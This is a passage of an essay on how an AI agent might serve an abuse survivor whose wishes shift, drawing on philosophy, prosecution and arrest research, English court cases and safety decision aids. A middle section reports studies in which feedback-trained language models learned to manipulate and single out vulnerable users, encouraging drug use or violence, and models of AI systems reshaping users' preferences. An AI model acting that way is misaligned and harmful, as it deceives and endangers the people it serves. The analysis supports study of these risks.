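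Frankfurt calls a person ambivalent when they side with both of two conflicting desires. A reluctant smoker also has conflicting desires, but sides with the desire not to smoke and regards the craving for a cigarette as something foreign. Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted rather than ambivalent, even if they give in and smoke.

If Ana thinks of missing her partner as a craving she wishes would pass, she is wholehearted about leaving, and an agent that helps her resist the craving is serving her will. If she stands by both her love and her wish to be safe, then on Frankfurt's account there is no fact about which she really wants, so better inference would not help.

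Feldman and Hazlett deny that people are generally better off wholehearted. Their example is Sergio, who has been seeing David for a few months. They dance, hike and cook together, but David groans whenever Sergio wants to discuss ideas. Part of Sergio wants to continue the relationship and part of him wants to end it. If he were wholehearted, he would leave. Suppose he would then be miserably lonely. He would rather have a relationship he is torn about than none, as would plenty of people.

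Other philosophers have criticized the ideal of wholeheartedness more broadly. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, disputes the claim that a mind ought to be free of such conflicts. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that the ideal makes ambivalence a character flaw, and recommends humility about a self that is multiple and precarious. On this view, an autonomous person can choose one option and still care about the reasons against it.

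Feldman and Hazlett's argument about Sergio shows only that being torn need not be what is wrong, not that it is good for Ana to stay with her partner. They accept that Sergio would be better off alone if David were a killer waiting for his chance. Being torn may even protect Ana. If she goes home still in two minds, she may keep the room booked and stay in touch with her friends, whereas a wholehearted return might mean cancelling the room and telling them that she had exaggerated.

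Frankfurt is right that being divided between conflicting wishes has drawbacks. But an agent should not press Ana to make up her mind just because a client with one wish is easier to serve.

### Attachments that form under control

Ana might stand by her attachment and still have formed it under conditions that nobody should live in. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to poor options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected that such preferences form without the person's awareness. He contrasted them with preferences that come from experience, which tend to survive when the options improve, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

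Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to abuse in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti seems to have seen the beatings as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum concluded that we can't judge what people are owed from what they have learned to accept. She argued that everyone is entitled to certain things, including safety from assault, whether or not they ask for them.

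Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), worried about how outsiders use this argument. A woman who puts up with something harmful may be making the best trade-off available to her, and saying that she cannot think for herself would be both false and insulting. Khader wants outsiders to ask whether a preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and whether it would change under better conditions, and to work out the answers with that person instead of deciding for her.

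Whether Ana's attachment should count for less depends partly on what she says. "He only hits me when I deserve it" expresses a belief about what she may expect from him, and it closely resembles Vasanti's belief. But "I miss him" expresses a feeling that may be older than the violence. Even if traumatic bonding has strengthened that feeling, it is still hers, and she would suffer the loss.

When a wish has a suspicious origin, it is reasonable to check whether Ana still has the wish when she has somewhere to live and nobody is threatening her. The origin alone isn't enough to discredit the wish, because Monday's request came from fear and we would have to discount that too. Her partner could use the same argument against that request by saying that her sister had turned her against him.

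Ana is best placed to say whether her attachment is really her own, and some survivors later say that theirs was not. A counsellor who has known her for months might reasonably suggest this to her. An agent with four days of messages has much less evidence, and if it told her that her love was a product of abuse, it would be telling her what she feels, as others already do.

### "Do not let me go back"

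Suppose Ana had added a line on Monday: "If I ask to go home, don't let me." She would be trying to turn her agent into a commitment device.

The closest precedent is the self-binding directive in psychiatry, in which a person writes while well that clinicians should treat them during a future episode of illness, even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law provides for such directives. They are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

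Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK and published the results in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021. Of the 565 who answered a question about self-binding directives, 82% were in favour, most of them because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Another 12% rejected the idea, some because they thought their wishes during an episode were valid too.

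The survey did not include survivors of abuse, whose situation differs. A person with bipolar disorder can list warning signs, such as sleepless nights or reckless spending, that are separate from the refusal of treatment. Ana's instruction has no separate sign, because the wish to go home would trigger the instruction and is also the wish it overrides. Clinicians can also assess whether a patient has lost the capacity to decide, but wanting to return to a partner is not evidence of that loss.

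Developers of AI agents already face a milder version of the problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order a burger. If the assistant refuses, Alice misses one meal or orders the burger herself.

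Refusing Ana could do far more damage. If her partner has threatened to hurt her sister unless Ana is home by midnight, an agent that blocks her messages or holds back her money leaves her with no safe option. The agent would also be deciding where she may go and whom she may contact, as a controlling partner does. When Ana wrote her instruction on Monday, she could not have anticipated everything that might make going home safer on Thursday.

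Ignoring her instruction would be wrong too, since it may be the most carefully considered thing she has said. She could choose a weaker commitment that slows her down without trapping her. For example, she could tell the agent to keep the room until Sunday whatever she says, or to suggest that she ring a particular friend before it writes to her partner. Such an instruction deserves more weight if she wrote it when she was calm, knows from experience how her wishes change, and said how she could cancel it.

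### An agent that changes the wishes it serves

The agent's replies may change Ana's wishes, which we have so far treated as something for it to infer. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this kind of influence. AI systems usually learn to maximise a reward function, which developers tend to assume stays the same. In the new model, a person's state of mind θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another, so the developer has to decide which reward function counts.

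In one example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he scores it at −100. But it turns him into a believer, so he is pleased to see more and scores each further one at +100. After the third, the total is positive. A system that maximises the sum of what Bob feels at each moment will therefore convert him against his original wishes.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Five of them correspond to ways of choosing between Ana's wishes:

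| Whose judgement counts | Meaning for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Follow whatever she wants now | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| The initial self | Hold her to Monday's request | Locks in a wish she may have good reason to drop |
| The final self | Do what she will approve of at the end | Gives the AI a free hand to shape her approval |
| A privileged self | Serve the informed and free Ana | Someone must decide who that is |
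| Every self | Act only if no self would prefer the AI to do nothing | May rule out every action |

The other three objectives are meant to limit influence, either by comparing how the person changes with how they would have changed without the AI, or by stopping the AI from planning ahead. They also fail in some cases. An AI that looks only one step ahead can still learn to offer clickbait, because the click comes at once and the disappointment comes later. Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be much use.

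*Constructive Alignment* objects to the rule that every self must agree because it expects the rule would often recommend inaction. If the agent does nothing in Ana's case, her booking runs out on Sunday, so inaction isn't neutral. The paper instead proposes limits on an AI's influence. The AI should not increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper commitments beyond a set tolerance, and the person should endorse the whole course of events when looking back at the end.

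Both limits have gaps. An agent could reduce Ana's inner conflict by talking her out of either her fear or her love, and both would score equally well on a measure of conflict. Her endorsement at the end comes after the agent has had time to influence her. Carroll and colleagues found this same weakness in relying on a person's final self.

Experiments suggest that harmful influence can arise without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to recognise them from text describing them as gullible or dependent, and behaved properly with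 everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings and backfired in others.

The users were simulated and the model was small by current standards, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often. The incentive would still exist with Ana. If she rates her agent on Thursday, when she wants to go home, she may give it a higher score for making that sound sensible.

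Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a person whose reflective side decides whether to open an app and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. The algorithm is designed to keep the person there as long as possible. Users who plan far enough ahead can teach it what they really want, while the rest end up serving its objective. A small signal, such as an extra click to show disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan. But Shirali assumes that the reflective side is the true one, and we do not know which side that is in Ana's case.

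In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that pushes a position, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". Asking Ana what she wants could also influence her, even though it seems to leave the decision to her.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which people thought about their careers either with an AI agent or by answering nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. The form asked for each decision once, but the agent asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed most ended with the most doubt, though they may have been pressed more because they were more hesitant to begin with. Nepal and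 colleagues still recommend that an agent limit how often it demands a decision, and that it accept when someone declines to make one.

When an agent asks a question matters as well as how often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a question as a way to get a missing requirement from a person whose attention is scarce. In that setting, asking later delays the work but does not change the answer, whereas Ana's answer might change. Suppose the chance of her saying she wants to stay away is 90% on Monday night, 60% on Tuesday, 40% on Wednesday and 20% on Thursday. An agent that asks only on Monday will usually hear that she wants to stay away, and one that asks only on Thursday will usually hear that she wants to go home.

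Neither agent has lied to Ana or argued with her, and both can truthfully say that they did what she asked. But each agent chose which of her wishes to follow by choosing when to ask. A developer could make this choice without noticing, for example by having the agent wait until a user seems less upset, which favors what the user wants when calmest. Asking on both days and showing Ana both answers would give the agent less power over the result, but it might unsettle her in the way Nepal and colleagues describe. Ana could also set the schedule herself, although she would have to do it on one of those days, and what she wanted that day could influence her choice.

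## What happens when authorities override a person's stated wish?

On Thursday, Ana's agent could act on her wish from Monday and refuse to help her go home. Police officers, prosecutors and judges have made similar decisions for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Until the 1980s, American police often treated violence at home as a private quarrel, and prosecutors seldom pressed charges unless the victim wanted them to. *A Comparison of Two Prosecution Policies in Cases of Intimate Partner Violence* (O'Sullivan, Davis and colleagues, 2007) traces the move away from this approach to campaigning by advocates, a lawsuit and an experiment. The lawsuit concerned Tracy Thurman, whose husband stabbed and kicked her almost to death while police officers in Torrington, Connecticut, looked on. In 1985 a court ordered the town to pay two million dollars. The experiment, in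 Minneapolis, suggested that arrest deters further violence. More than half of the states then adopted mandatory arrest, which requires officers to arrest a suspect when they have good evidence of a domestic assault, whatever the victim wants.

Mandatory arrest brought prosecutors many cases that the victims had never wanted, and by 1996 two thirds of prosecutors' offices had some form of no-drop policy. These policies vary widely. San Diego's prosecutors used emergency call recordings, photographs and witnesses so they could proceed without the victim's testimony. Some offices order her to testify and can have her detained if she refuses. Others file charges, try to persuade her to cooperate, and drop the case if she remains opposed. *Transforming Aggressive Prosecution Policies* notes that under the stricter policies, a case can continue even if the victim takes back her account and testifies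 for the defence.

### Why override a victim, and why not?

A no-drop policy is a commitment device, but it can also shield victims from pressure, because a man gains nothing by threatening a woman who can't drop the charges. Supporters also say that stopping a crime should not be the victim's job, and that the state has to consider the man's future partners as well as his current one. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that a prosecutor who drops a case at a woman's request, and then learns that the man has killed her, is likely to ignore such requests from then on. That reaction is understandable, but we can't tell from a single death which policy prevents more deaths.

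The main objection is that overriding a victim repeats what her partner has done to her. The researcher David Ford argued in 1991 that abuse takes away a woman's control over her life, and that prosecuting against her wishes takes away more of it, whereas prosecuting at her request restores some. Critics cited in *Evidence‐Based and Victim‐Centered Prosecutorial Policies* add that prosecuting against victims' wishes may provoke retaliation and discourage women from calling the police again. However, weak evidence from Aizer and Dal Bó suggests that it leads more women to call.

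The two sides also disagree about who judges danger better. If prosecution generally deters violent men, a prosecutor may protect a woman by ignoring her objection. But if its effect depends on the man, she may know something the prosecutor does not. The research on women's predictions doesn't clearly favor either side, because their fear ratings were informative but often wrong.

### What happened when women could drop the charges?

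An experiment in Indianapolis tested whether letting victims stop a prosecution makes them less safe. *Indianapolis Domestic Violence Prosecution Experiment, Final Report* (1993) covers men charged with minor assaults on female partners between June 1986 and August 1987. In 480 cases, the woman had made the complaint herself at the prosecutor's office.

The researchers randomly chose whether the man was summoned to court or arrested on a warrant. They also randomly assigned each case to one of four prosecution policies. The woman could drop the charges under only one of them. Under the other three, prosecutors sought counselling instead of a conviction, a conviction with compulsory counselling, or an ordinary sentence such as a fine or jail.

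Six months after the cases ended, the policies built around counselling had protected women no better than ordinary sentencing. But women were more likely to be safe from further violence if the man had been arrested on a warrant and they were allowed to drop the charges. This difference was statistically significant, so it was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was not necessarily large.

The final report's abstract describes the safer women as having been "permitted to drop charges", while the abstract for Ford and Regoli (1993), in *Indianapolis Domestic Violence Prosecution Experiment*, describes them as women who "dropped charges". The difference matters because only the permission was assigned at random. Each woman who had it chose whether to use it, and she might have dropped charges because the man had calmed down or because he had threatened her. Comparing women who dropped charges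 with women who went ahead would therefore mix the effect of dropping charges with the reasons for it.

The Indianapolis result is a reason to let women decide whether to drop charges, but not a reason to advise them to drop them. An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 women are allowed to drop charges. Of the 40 who do, 16 (40%) are assaulted again, and of the 60 who go ahead, nine (15%) are, for a total of 25. Among another 100 women who aren't allowed to drop charges, suppose 35 are assaulted again. Permission has then made women safer on average, even though those who dropped charges were assaulted more often than those who went ahead or never had the choice.

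Permission to drop the charges may have helped women by giving them something to bargain with. A woman can offer to drop them if her partner leaves her alone, and his arrest shows him that the charges are serious. This would fit Ford's view of prosecution as a source of power for victims. If pressure to drop the charges had been the main danger, we would expect permission to have made women less safe.

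The best result could owe something to luck, because two ways of bringing the man to court and four policies make eight combinations, with about 60 women in each if the researchers divided the cases evenly. These women had also all initially asked for a prosecution. The experiment did not offer permission in the other 198 cases, where police had arrested the man at the scene, so it cannot show whether permission would help a woman who never wanted him charged.

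### The arrest experiments

In the Minneapolis experiment, researchers randomly assigned officers to arrest the suspect, send him away or counsel the couple. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) reports that police records showed repeat offences by 13% of the arrest group and 26% of the comparison group. In interviews with victims, the figures were 19% and 37%. But officers often departed from their instructions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

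Five later experiments gave mixed results. Arrest tended to reduce repeat violence by employed men, perhaps because they had more to lose. Among unemployed men, it had no effect in some cities and doubled repeat offending in others. A combined analysis of all six experiments found a small average benefit.

The Milwaukee experiment of 1987–88 was one of the five. When officers had enough evidence to arrest someone for a minor domestic assault, they phoned the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope and told them whether to arrest the suspect or only warn him. Officers followed these instructions in 98% of cases. The researchers excluded cases of serious injury. One group of arrested suspects spent an average of four and a half hours in custody, and the other spent an average of eleven. Prosecutors pursued only 5% of the arrests.

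Twenty-three years later, researchers searched death records for the 1,125 victims, of whom 89% were women and 70% were African American.

| | Partner arrested | Partner warned |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, per 1,000 victims | 92.8 | 56.6 |
| Murders, per 1,000 victims | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Victims whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died, with a margin of error from 2% to 163%. The two groups had equal murder rates, but this is weak evidence that arrest has no effect on murder, because only three of the 91 deaths were murders. Heart disease and other illnesses caused most of the deaths.

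The difference was almost entirely among African American victims, whose death rate was 98% higher when their partners were arrested rather than warned. For white victims, it was 9% higher. The difference was largest among African American victims with jobs, of whom 14 of the 125 whose partners were arrested had died, compared with none of the 67 whose partners were warned.

Nobody knows why an arrest would have this effect. The researchers suggested that seeing a partner arrested could cause lasting stress that damages the heart, but they had not measured stress. They described the study as exploratory and had not predicted its result. They also ran 22 tests for differences between subgroups and found four significant ones, when chance alone would produce about one. The arrest and warning groups differed somewhat at the start despite random assignment, but adjusting for this made the gap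 in deaths larger. The researchers called for similar follow-ups of the experiments in Charlotte, Miami and Omaha.

The Milwaukee study also did not test what happens when police override a victim, because the envelopes assigned an arrest or a warning regardless of what she wanted. Some victims may have wanted an arrest when their partner got a warning, so the extra deaths can't be attributed to ignoring victims' wishes. They are still a reason to check for harms that nobody set out to measure.

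### Newer evidence from England

More recent studies are more favourable to arrest. In *Deterrence or Backlash?*, Amaral, Dahl and colleagues (2026) analysed over 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands and found that arrest reduced further calls over the next year by 51%.

Amaral and colleagues could not measure the effect of arrest by comparing calls that led to an arrest with calls that did not, because officers are more likely to arrest the more dangerous men. In the 2022 version of the study, that comparison showed no difference. Instead, they used the fact that some officers arrest more readily than others, and that which officers respond to a call depends largely on who is free. Suppose one team arrests someone in 10% of its calls and another in 20%, and that 50% of the first team's calls and 47% of the second team's lead to another call within a year.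 If the two teams handle similar cases, the ten extra arrests per 100 calls prevented three repeat calls, so each extra arrest cut the chance of a repeat by 30 percentage points on average.

This method measures the effect of arrest only in cases where the decision depends on which officers turn up. It cannot show what would happen if police arrested men whom even the strictest officers now do not arrest.

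Calls could also fall because women stop reporting violence. If fear of retaliation were stopping them, calls from victims should have fallen much more than calls from neighbours and others, but both fell by similar amounts. That makes a real fall in violence more likely, though this comparison would miss any violence that nobody reports.

Part of the benefit comes quickly. In the 2023 version, Amaral and colleagues found that arrest almost eliminated a large spike in repeat violence in the 48 hours after a call. They think arrest gives people time to cool off.

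Black and colleagues studied criminal charges instead of arrests, using records from Greater Manchester Police. They gave more weight to uncharged cases that resembled the charged ones, and estimated that charges reduced repeat violence by about five percentage points, or almost 40%. The estimate is reliable only if the records include everything that affects both charging and later violence. For example, a victim who supports charges may also be more ready to leave, and the records may not show that readiness.

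They also studied the formal risk assessments that English police carry out. Victims whom officers grade as high risk receive help with safety and housing. The assessments had no discernible effect on repeat violence. Identifying a person in danger may do little if the help that follows is too weak.

The Milwaukee and West Midlands findings may both be right. The Milwaukee finding concerns deaths over 23 years, and the West Midlands finding concerns emergency calls over one year. What followed an arrest may also have differed, since prosecutors dropped nearly all the Milwaukee cases, whereas arrest in the West Midlands made charges and further custody more likely. Neither English study separates victims who wanted the police to act from victims who did not.

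### Two policies in one city

New York City allows a more direct comparison because the Bronx and Brooklyn share a police force and state laws but elect their own prosecutors. In the Bronx, staff ask the victim to come in and sign a complaint, usually within about four hours of the arrest and at most within 24. If she refuses or they can't find her, they generally decline the case. Brooklyn's prosecutors file more than 99% of domestic violence cases, whatever the victim wants. If she remains opposed and they lack other evidence, the court usually dismisses the case after about three months.

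O'Sullivan and colleagues compared 272 cases that Bronx prosecutors had declined with 211 that Brooklyn prosecutors had filed but the Bronx would probably have declined. Over six months, they found no significant difference in how often police rearrested the men, though Brooklyn's policy cost more. New arrests in Brooklyn were more likely to be for felonies. The violence may have been worse, or prosecutors may charge the same act more severely when a man already has a case pending.

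Filing cases against victims' wishes looks like a waste of money on those results alone, but most of the 35 victims the researchers interviewed from the two boroughs preferred Brooklyn's policy. Many wanted the temporary order of protection that the court issued while a case was pending, and many wanted more than 24 hours to decide about prosecution.

The study was not an experiment, most violence does not lead to a rearrest, and 35 people are too few to represent victims in general. Still, the interviews suggest that "Do you want to drop this?" is too narrow a question. A woman can oppose a conviction and still want her partner kept away for a few weeks. O'Sullivan and colleagues recommended filing cases first, then giving the victim and prosecutor a few weeks to decide whether to continue.

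### Adults with capacity in the English courts

English law normally lets adults make dangerous choices. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a court can decide for someone whose mind or brain is impaired in a way that leaves them unable to decide for themselves. A frightened person may have no such impairment, but the High Court also has an older power, called its inherent jurisdiction, to protect vulnerable adults in situations that legislation doesn't cover.

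The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2012 that this power had survived the 2005 Act, in a case summarised in 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012). DL, a man in his fifties, lived with his parents, who were 90 and 85 according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (2012). The local council alleged that he was violent, controlled their visitors and pressed his father to sign over the house. He disputed much of this, and the judges assumed it was true only to settle the legal question.

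The judges held that the court can protect an adult who has capacity but is under constraint, coercion or undue influence, or is otherwise unable to choose freely. An unwise choice alone does not justify intervention, and any order must be necessary and proportionate. The judges favoured a "facilitative, rather than dictatorial" approach that restores a person's ability to decide. The orders in the case restrained the son and did not restrict the parents' choices. But the judges refused to limit the court's power to giving people temporary space to make up their minds.

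The High Court went further in *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019). Douglas Meyers was a 97-year-old navy veteran, blind and diabetic, who lived in his bungalow with a son who used drugs and frightened away his carers. One day in September 2018, he rang an emergency care line 15 times. Social workers found him dehydrated and hungry, with no mattress or heating.

His wishes changed much as Ana's did. In early October he told the court that he did not want his son to live with him, and he gave his son formal notice to leave. By 6 November he wanted to go home and live with his son, and he did not change his mind again. He told the judge that he had promised his late wife to look after their son, and that he had fought in the Second World War for freedom of choice. He said he would rather die because of his son than live without him.

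The judge, Mr Justice Hayden, accepted that Meyers had capacity and saw no evidence that the son had forced him to do anything. A social worker was certain that there was no longer any coercion. But Hayden concluded that love, guilt and duty had bound the two men so closely that neither was fully autonomous. To protect Meyers's life, he barred him from living with his son. Meyers could return to the bungalow with carers if his son moved out.

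Hayden found it hard to reconcile the father's willingness to risk death with his obvious appetite for life and his hope of reaching 100. That is weak evidence that the choice was not really his, because a man can want to live to 100 and want even more to be with his son. The father had already come close to dying, which was a stronger ground for the order. Meyers's lawyer argued that orders against the son would serve the purpose better, because the father would in practice be stuck in the care home while the son remained in the bungalow. Hayden replied that he was restricting the father's choices, not his liberty, and told the council to look into removing the son.

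Courts have continued to use the power. In the High Court's *Wakefield Metropolitan District Council v FH & Ors* (2024), a seriously ill woman with capacity depended for care on her husband of some sixty years. In 2021 Mr Justice Cobb heard a recording of him abusing her after she had apparently fallen out of bed. She said she loved him and wanted to go home, but the judge sent her to a care home and allowed staff to use modest restraint if necessary. He did not doubt that the couple loved each other, but in 2024, with her lawyers' agreement, he ordered that her husband could see her only under supervision, which she found intrusive.

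Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The inherent jurisdiction* points out that neither Wakefield judgment discusses the laws that might have covered the case, such as those on protection orders in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021. It also quotes Ireland's Law Reform Commission, which wants to replace the equivalent Irish power with legislation that sets clear thresholds, because that power leaves too much to individual judges.

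It is uncertain whether a court would use this power for Ana. Judges have declined to define "vulnerable adult", and one of the leading cases concerned an 18-year-old. But the people in the three cases above were old, and Meyers and the Wakefield wife needed daily care. In another case, quoted on the legal blog Suesspicious Minds, the judge stressed that courts should use the power rarely and not treat a person as unable to decide merely because her decisions are unwise.

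### What carries over to an AI agent

The evidence for arrest gives little support for an agent refusing to help Ana go home, because an arrest restricts her partner, at least for a few hours, while a refusal restricts only Ana. The argument about shielding victims from pressure also applies poorly to the agent. It works for prosecutors because a violent man can't end a prosecution by threatening his partner. But he can make Ana delete the agent, or take her phone and write the message himself.

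An agent also lacks the authority and the safeguards that go with these decisions. Police officers have legal powers of arrest and public duties, and a victim can sue if they fail her, as Thurman did. Meyers had lawyers and a psychiatrist's report, spoke to the judge himself, and received written reasons. If Ana's agent overruled her based on four days of messages, she would have none of these safeguards and might not even learn that it had overruled her.

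Some lessons do carry over to an agent. Some of the Bronx victims wanted more than 24 hours, and an agent can give a person more time to decide by keeping options open. Ana's room is paid for until Sunday, so the agent can keep the booking even though she is going home. The Indianapolis result suggests, more tentatively, that strong help may work better when the person can call it off. The judges in DL preferred to remove whatever was interfering with a person's choice before making the choice for them. An agent cannot restrain Ana's partner, but it can help her find money, legal advice or somewhere else to live.

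Unlike any of these steps, calling the police would be irreversible. If Ana lived somewhere with mandatory arrest and a strict no-drop policy, one call could lead to an arrest and a prosecution that neither she nor the agent could stop.

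## Can a decision aid help a person weigh attachment against fear?

Ana's agent could help her work out what matters most to her, as an alternative to overruling her or carrying out her latest message. Doctors use decision aids for this when a patient faces a hard choice, such as between treatments with different risks. *A web-based intervention for abused women* (Koziol-McLain, Vandal and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 115 trials in which decision aids improved patients' knowledge and left fewer of them undecided.

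Researchers in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and Canada have built similar aids for women with violent partners. All of the aids are based on one American design, and a woman can use them on her own through a website or an app.

### From priorities to a plan

The New Zealand aid, isafe, begins with five priorities:

- having resources, such as housing and income
- keeping my privacy
- my child's well-being
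- feelings for my partner, meaning love or concern
- my concern for safety, including that of family and friends

The woman compares five priorities two at a time, which makes ten pairs, and for each pair she moves a slider towards the one that matters more to her. The program converts her answers into weights and shows her a summary. The program counts love as one of her priorities, not as a symptom.

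She then completes the Danger Assessment. In the RAVE study, it predicted severe assaults better than women's own ratings did, though far from perfectly. myPlan, a newer American app, labels a score below 8 "variable" danger, 8 to 13 "increased", 14 to 17 "severe", and anything higher "extreme" (Sabri, Glass and colleagues, 2021, *A technology-based intervention to improve safety, mental health and empowerment outcomes*). In isafe, a woman can change her priorities after seeing her score.

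The last step is a safety plan, which does not have to involve leaving. A woman using the Canadian aid, iCAN, indicates whether she plans to stay, separate, remain separated or return, or is unsure. iCAN then recommends some of its 46 strategies, on matters such as legal help, health and home security (Ford-Gilboe, Varcoe and colleagues, 2017, *A tailored online safety and health intervention*). She can remove any of the recommended strategies and add others. If Ana used iCAN on Thursday, she could say that she was returning to her partner and get a safety plan for her return.

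The Australian aid, I-DECIDE, has an extra step for women who seem ambivalent or unaware that they are being abused. Before they get a plan, they complete an exercise on the good and bad sides of the relationship.

### How comparisons become weights

isafe calculates the weights with the analytic hierarchy process, a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Suppose Ana compares only three priorities. She says that safety counts twice as much as her feelings for her partner and four times as much as resources, and that her feelings count twice as much as resources. Each row of the table shows how many times as much one priority counts as each of the others.

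| | Safety | Feelings | Resources | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Feelings | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Resources | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the mean of the first row is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. The three means add up to 3.5, and dividing each by 3.5 gives the weights. Saaty's calculation uses matrix algebra, but with three priorities it gives the same weights.

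To use these weights to decide whether to go home, Ana would also have to score each option on each priority. The last steps listed in *How to make a decision*, an introduction to the method, are to combine the judgements into an overall outcome and check how sensitive it is to changes in them. Suppose she gives home 0.2 for safety, 0.9 for feelings and 0.7 for resources, and gives staying away 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. Home then scores 0.57 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.7, or about 0.47, and staying away scores about 0.53.

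But if she fears that her partner will hunt her down, she might rate home 0.4 for safety and staying away 0.6. Home now scores higher, 0.59 to 0.41, although her priorities haven't changed. The safety aids stop at the weights and leave this last step to the woman. That seems wise, because the result can depend on a forecast that neither she nor the program can make with confidence.

### When the answers go round in a circle

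Now suppose Ana says that safety counts twice as much as feelings, feelings four times as much as resources, and resources twice as much as safety. No set of weights can fit all three answers, but the method still returns one:

| | Safety | Feelings | Resources | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Feelings | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.41 |
| Resources | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

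Feelings rank first, even though Ana said safety matters twice as much. In I-DECIDE, a woman's top priority helps determine which actions the program suggests, so a result like this could affect her plan.

Saaty's method includes a check for such conflicts. Multiply each number in the safety row by the weight of the priority it refers to, add the results, and divide by the weight of safety:

(1 × 0.327 + 2 × 0.413 + 0.5 × 0.260) / 0.327 = 3.92

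This number, λ (lambda), equals the number of priorities, n, when the answers fit together perfectly. In the first table it is exactly 3. The further λ rises above n, the worse the answers fit:

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = (3.92 − 3) / 2 = 0.46

Random answers about three priorities give an average index of about 0.58. Dividing Ana's 0.46 by 0.58 gives a consistency ratio of about 0.79, so her answers are nearly as inconsistent as random ones. The usual limit is 0.1, which allows for some imprecision. If Ana had given the first set of answers but said safety counted eight times rather than four times as much as resources, the ratio would have been about 0.05.

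A ratio of 0.79 could mean that Ana pushed a slider the wrong way. She would probably correct it if the program showed her the three answers together. Or she may have thought of different situations for different comparisons. Comparing safety with feelings might remind her of Monday night, while comparing resources with safety might make her think about Sunday, when the room runs out. Each answer would then be sensible, and the mistake would be asking about "safety" as if it meant the same thing every time.

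Or she may be ambivalent, with no settled ranking for the program to find. If she recognises the conflict and stands by all three answers, changing them to bring the ratio below 0.1 would make her look more decided than she is.

But the ratio is a poor test of ambivalence. Suppose that on Monday Ana says safety counts four times as much as feelings, and on Thursday she says the reverse. Two priorities make only one pair, so her answers are perfectly consistent within each session. If the program averaged the two sessions, each priority would get a weight of 0.5, the same as for a woman who left the slider in the middle because she had no preference. Keeping the sessions separate would show that Ana had reversed her priorities, and by how much.

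The published accounts of isafe, I-DECIDE and iCAN describe showing women a summary of their priorities, a message about the top one and a graph, but not a consistency ratio. Women may therefore see a neat ranking with no sign that their answers conflicted. Tarzia, Valpied and colleagues (2017) report in *Methodological and Ethical Challenges in a Web-Based Randomized Controlled Trial* that women could not change their answers after finishing a session of I-DECIDE.

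### Decisional conflict

*Computerized Aid Improves Safety Decision Process for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Glass, Eden and colleagues, 2010) reports the first test of the American design, in which 90 women in shelters or support groups used the aid once. Afterwards, the women felt more supported and had less decisional conflict. The Danger Assessment put 69% of them in severe or extreme danger, but only 60% had ever made a safety plan. The study compared the same women before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from having a private hour to think.

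A decisional conflict score measures how uninformed, unclear about their values, unsupported and uncertain a person feels about a decision. In the iCAN version, women answer 13 questions, each scored 0 for yes, 2 for unsure and 4 for no. The score therefore covers more than whether a woman is torn between two options. If Ana knew her options, had good support and was clear that she cares about both safety and her partner, she would score low on most of the questions and still be ambivalent.

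A lower score is also not always an improvement. If Ana's partner persuaded her that she had imagined the danger, she might feel better informed and more certain, which would lower her score. The score can show whether a woman feels uninformed or uncertain, but not whether she is right about her situation or whether her decision is her own.

### What the larger trials found

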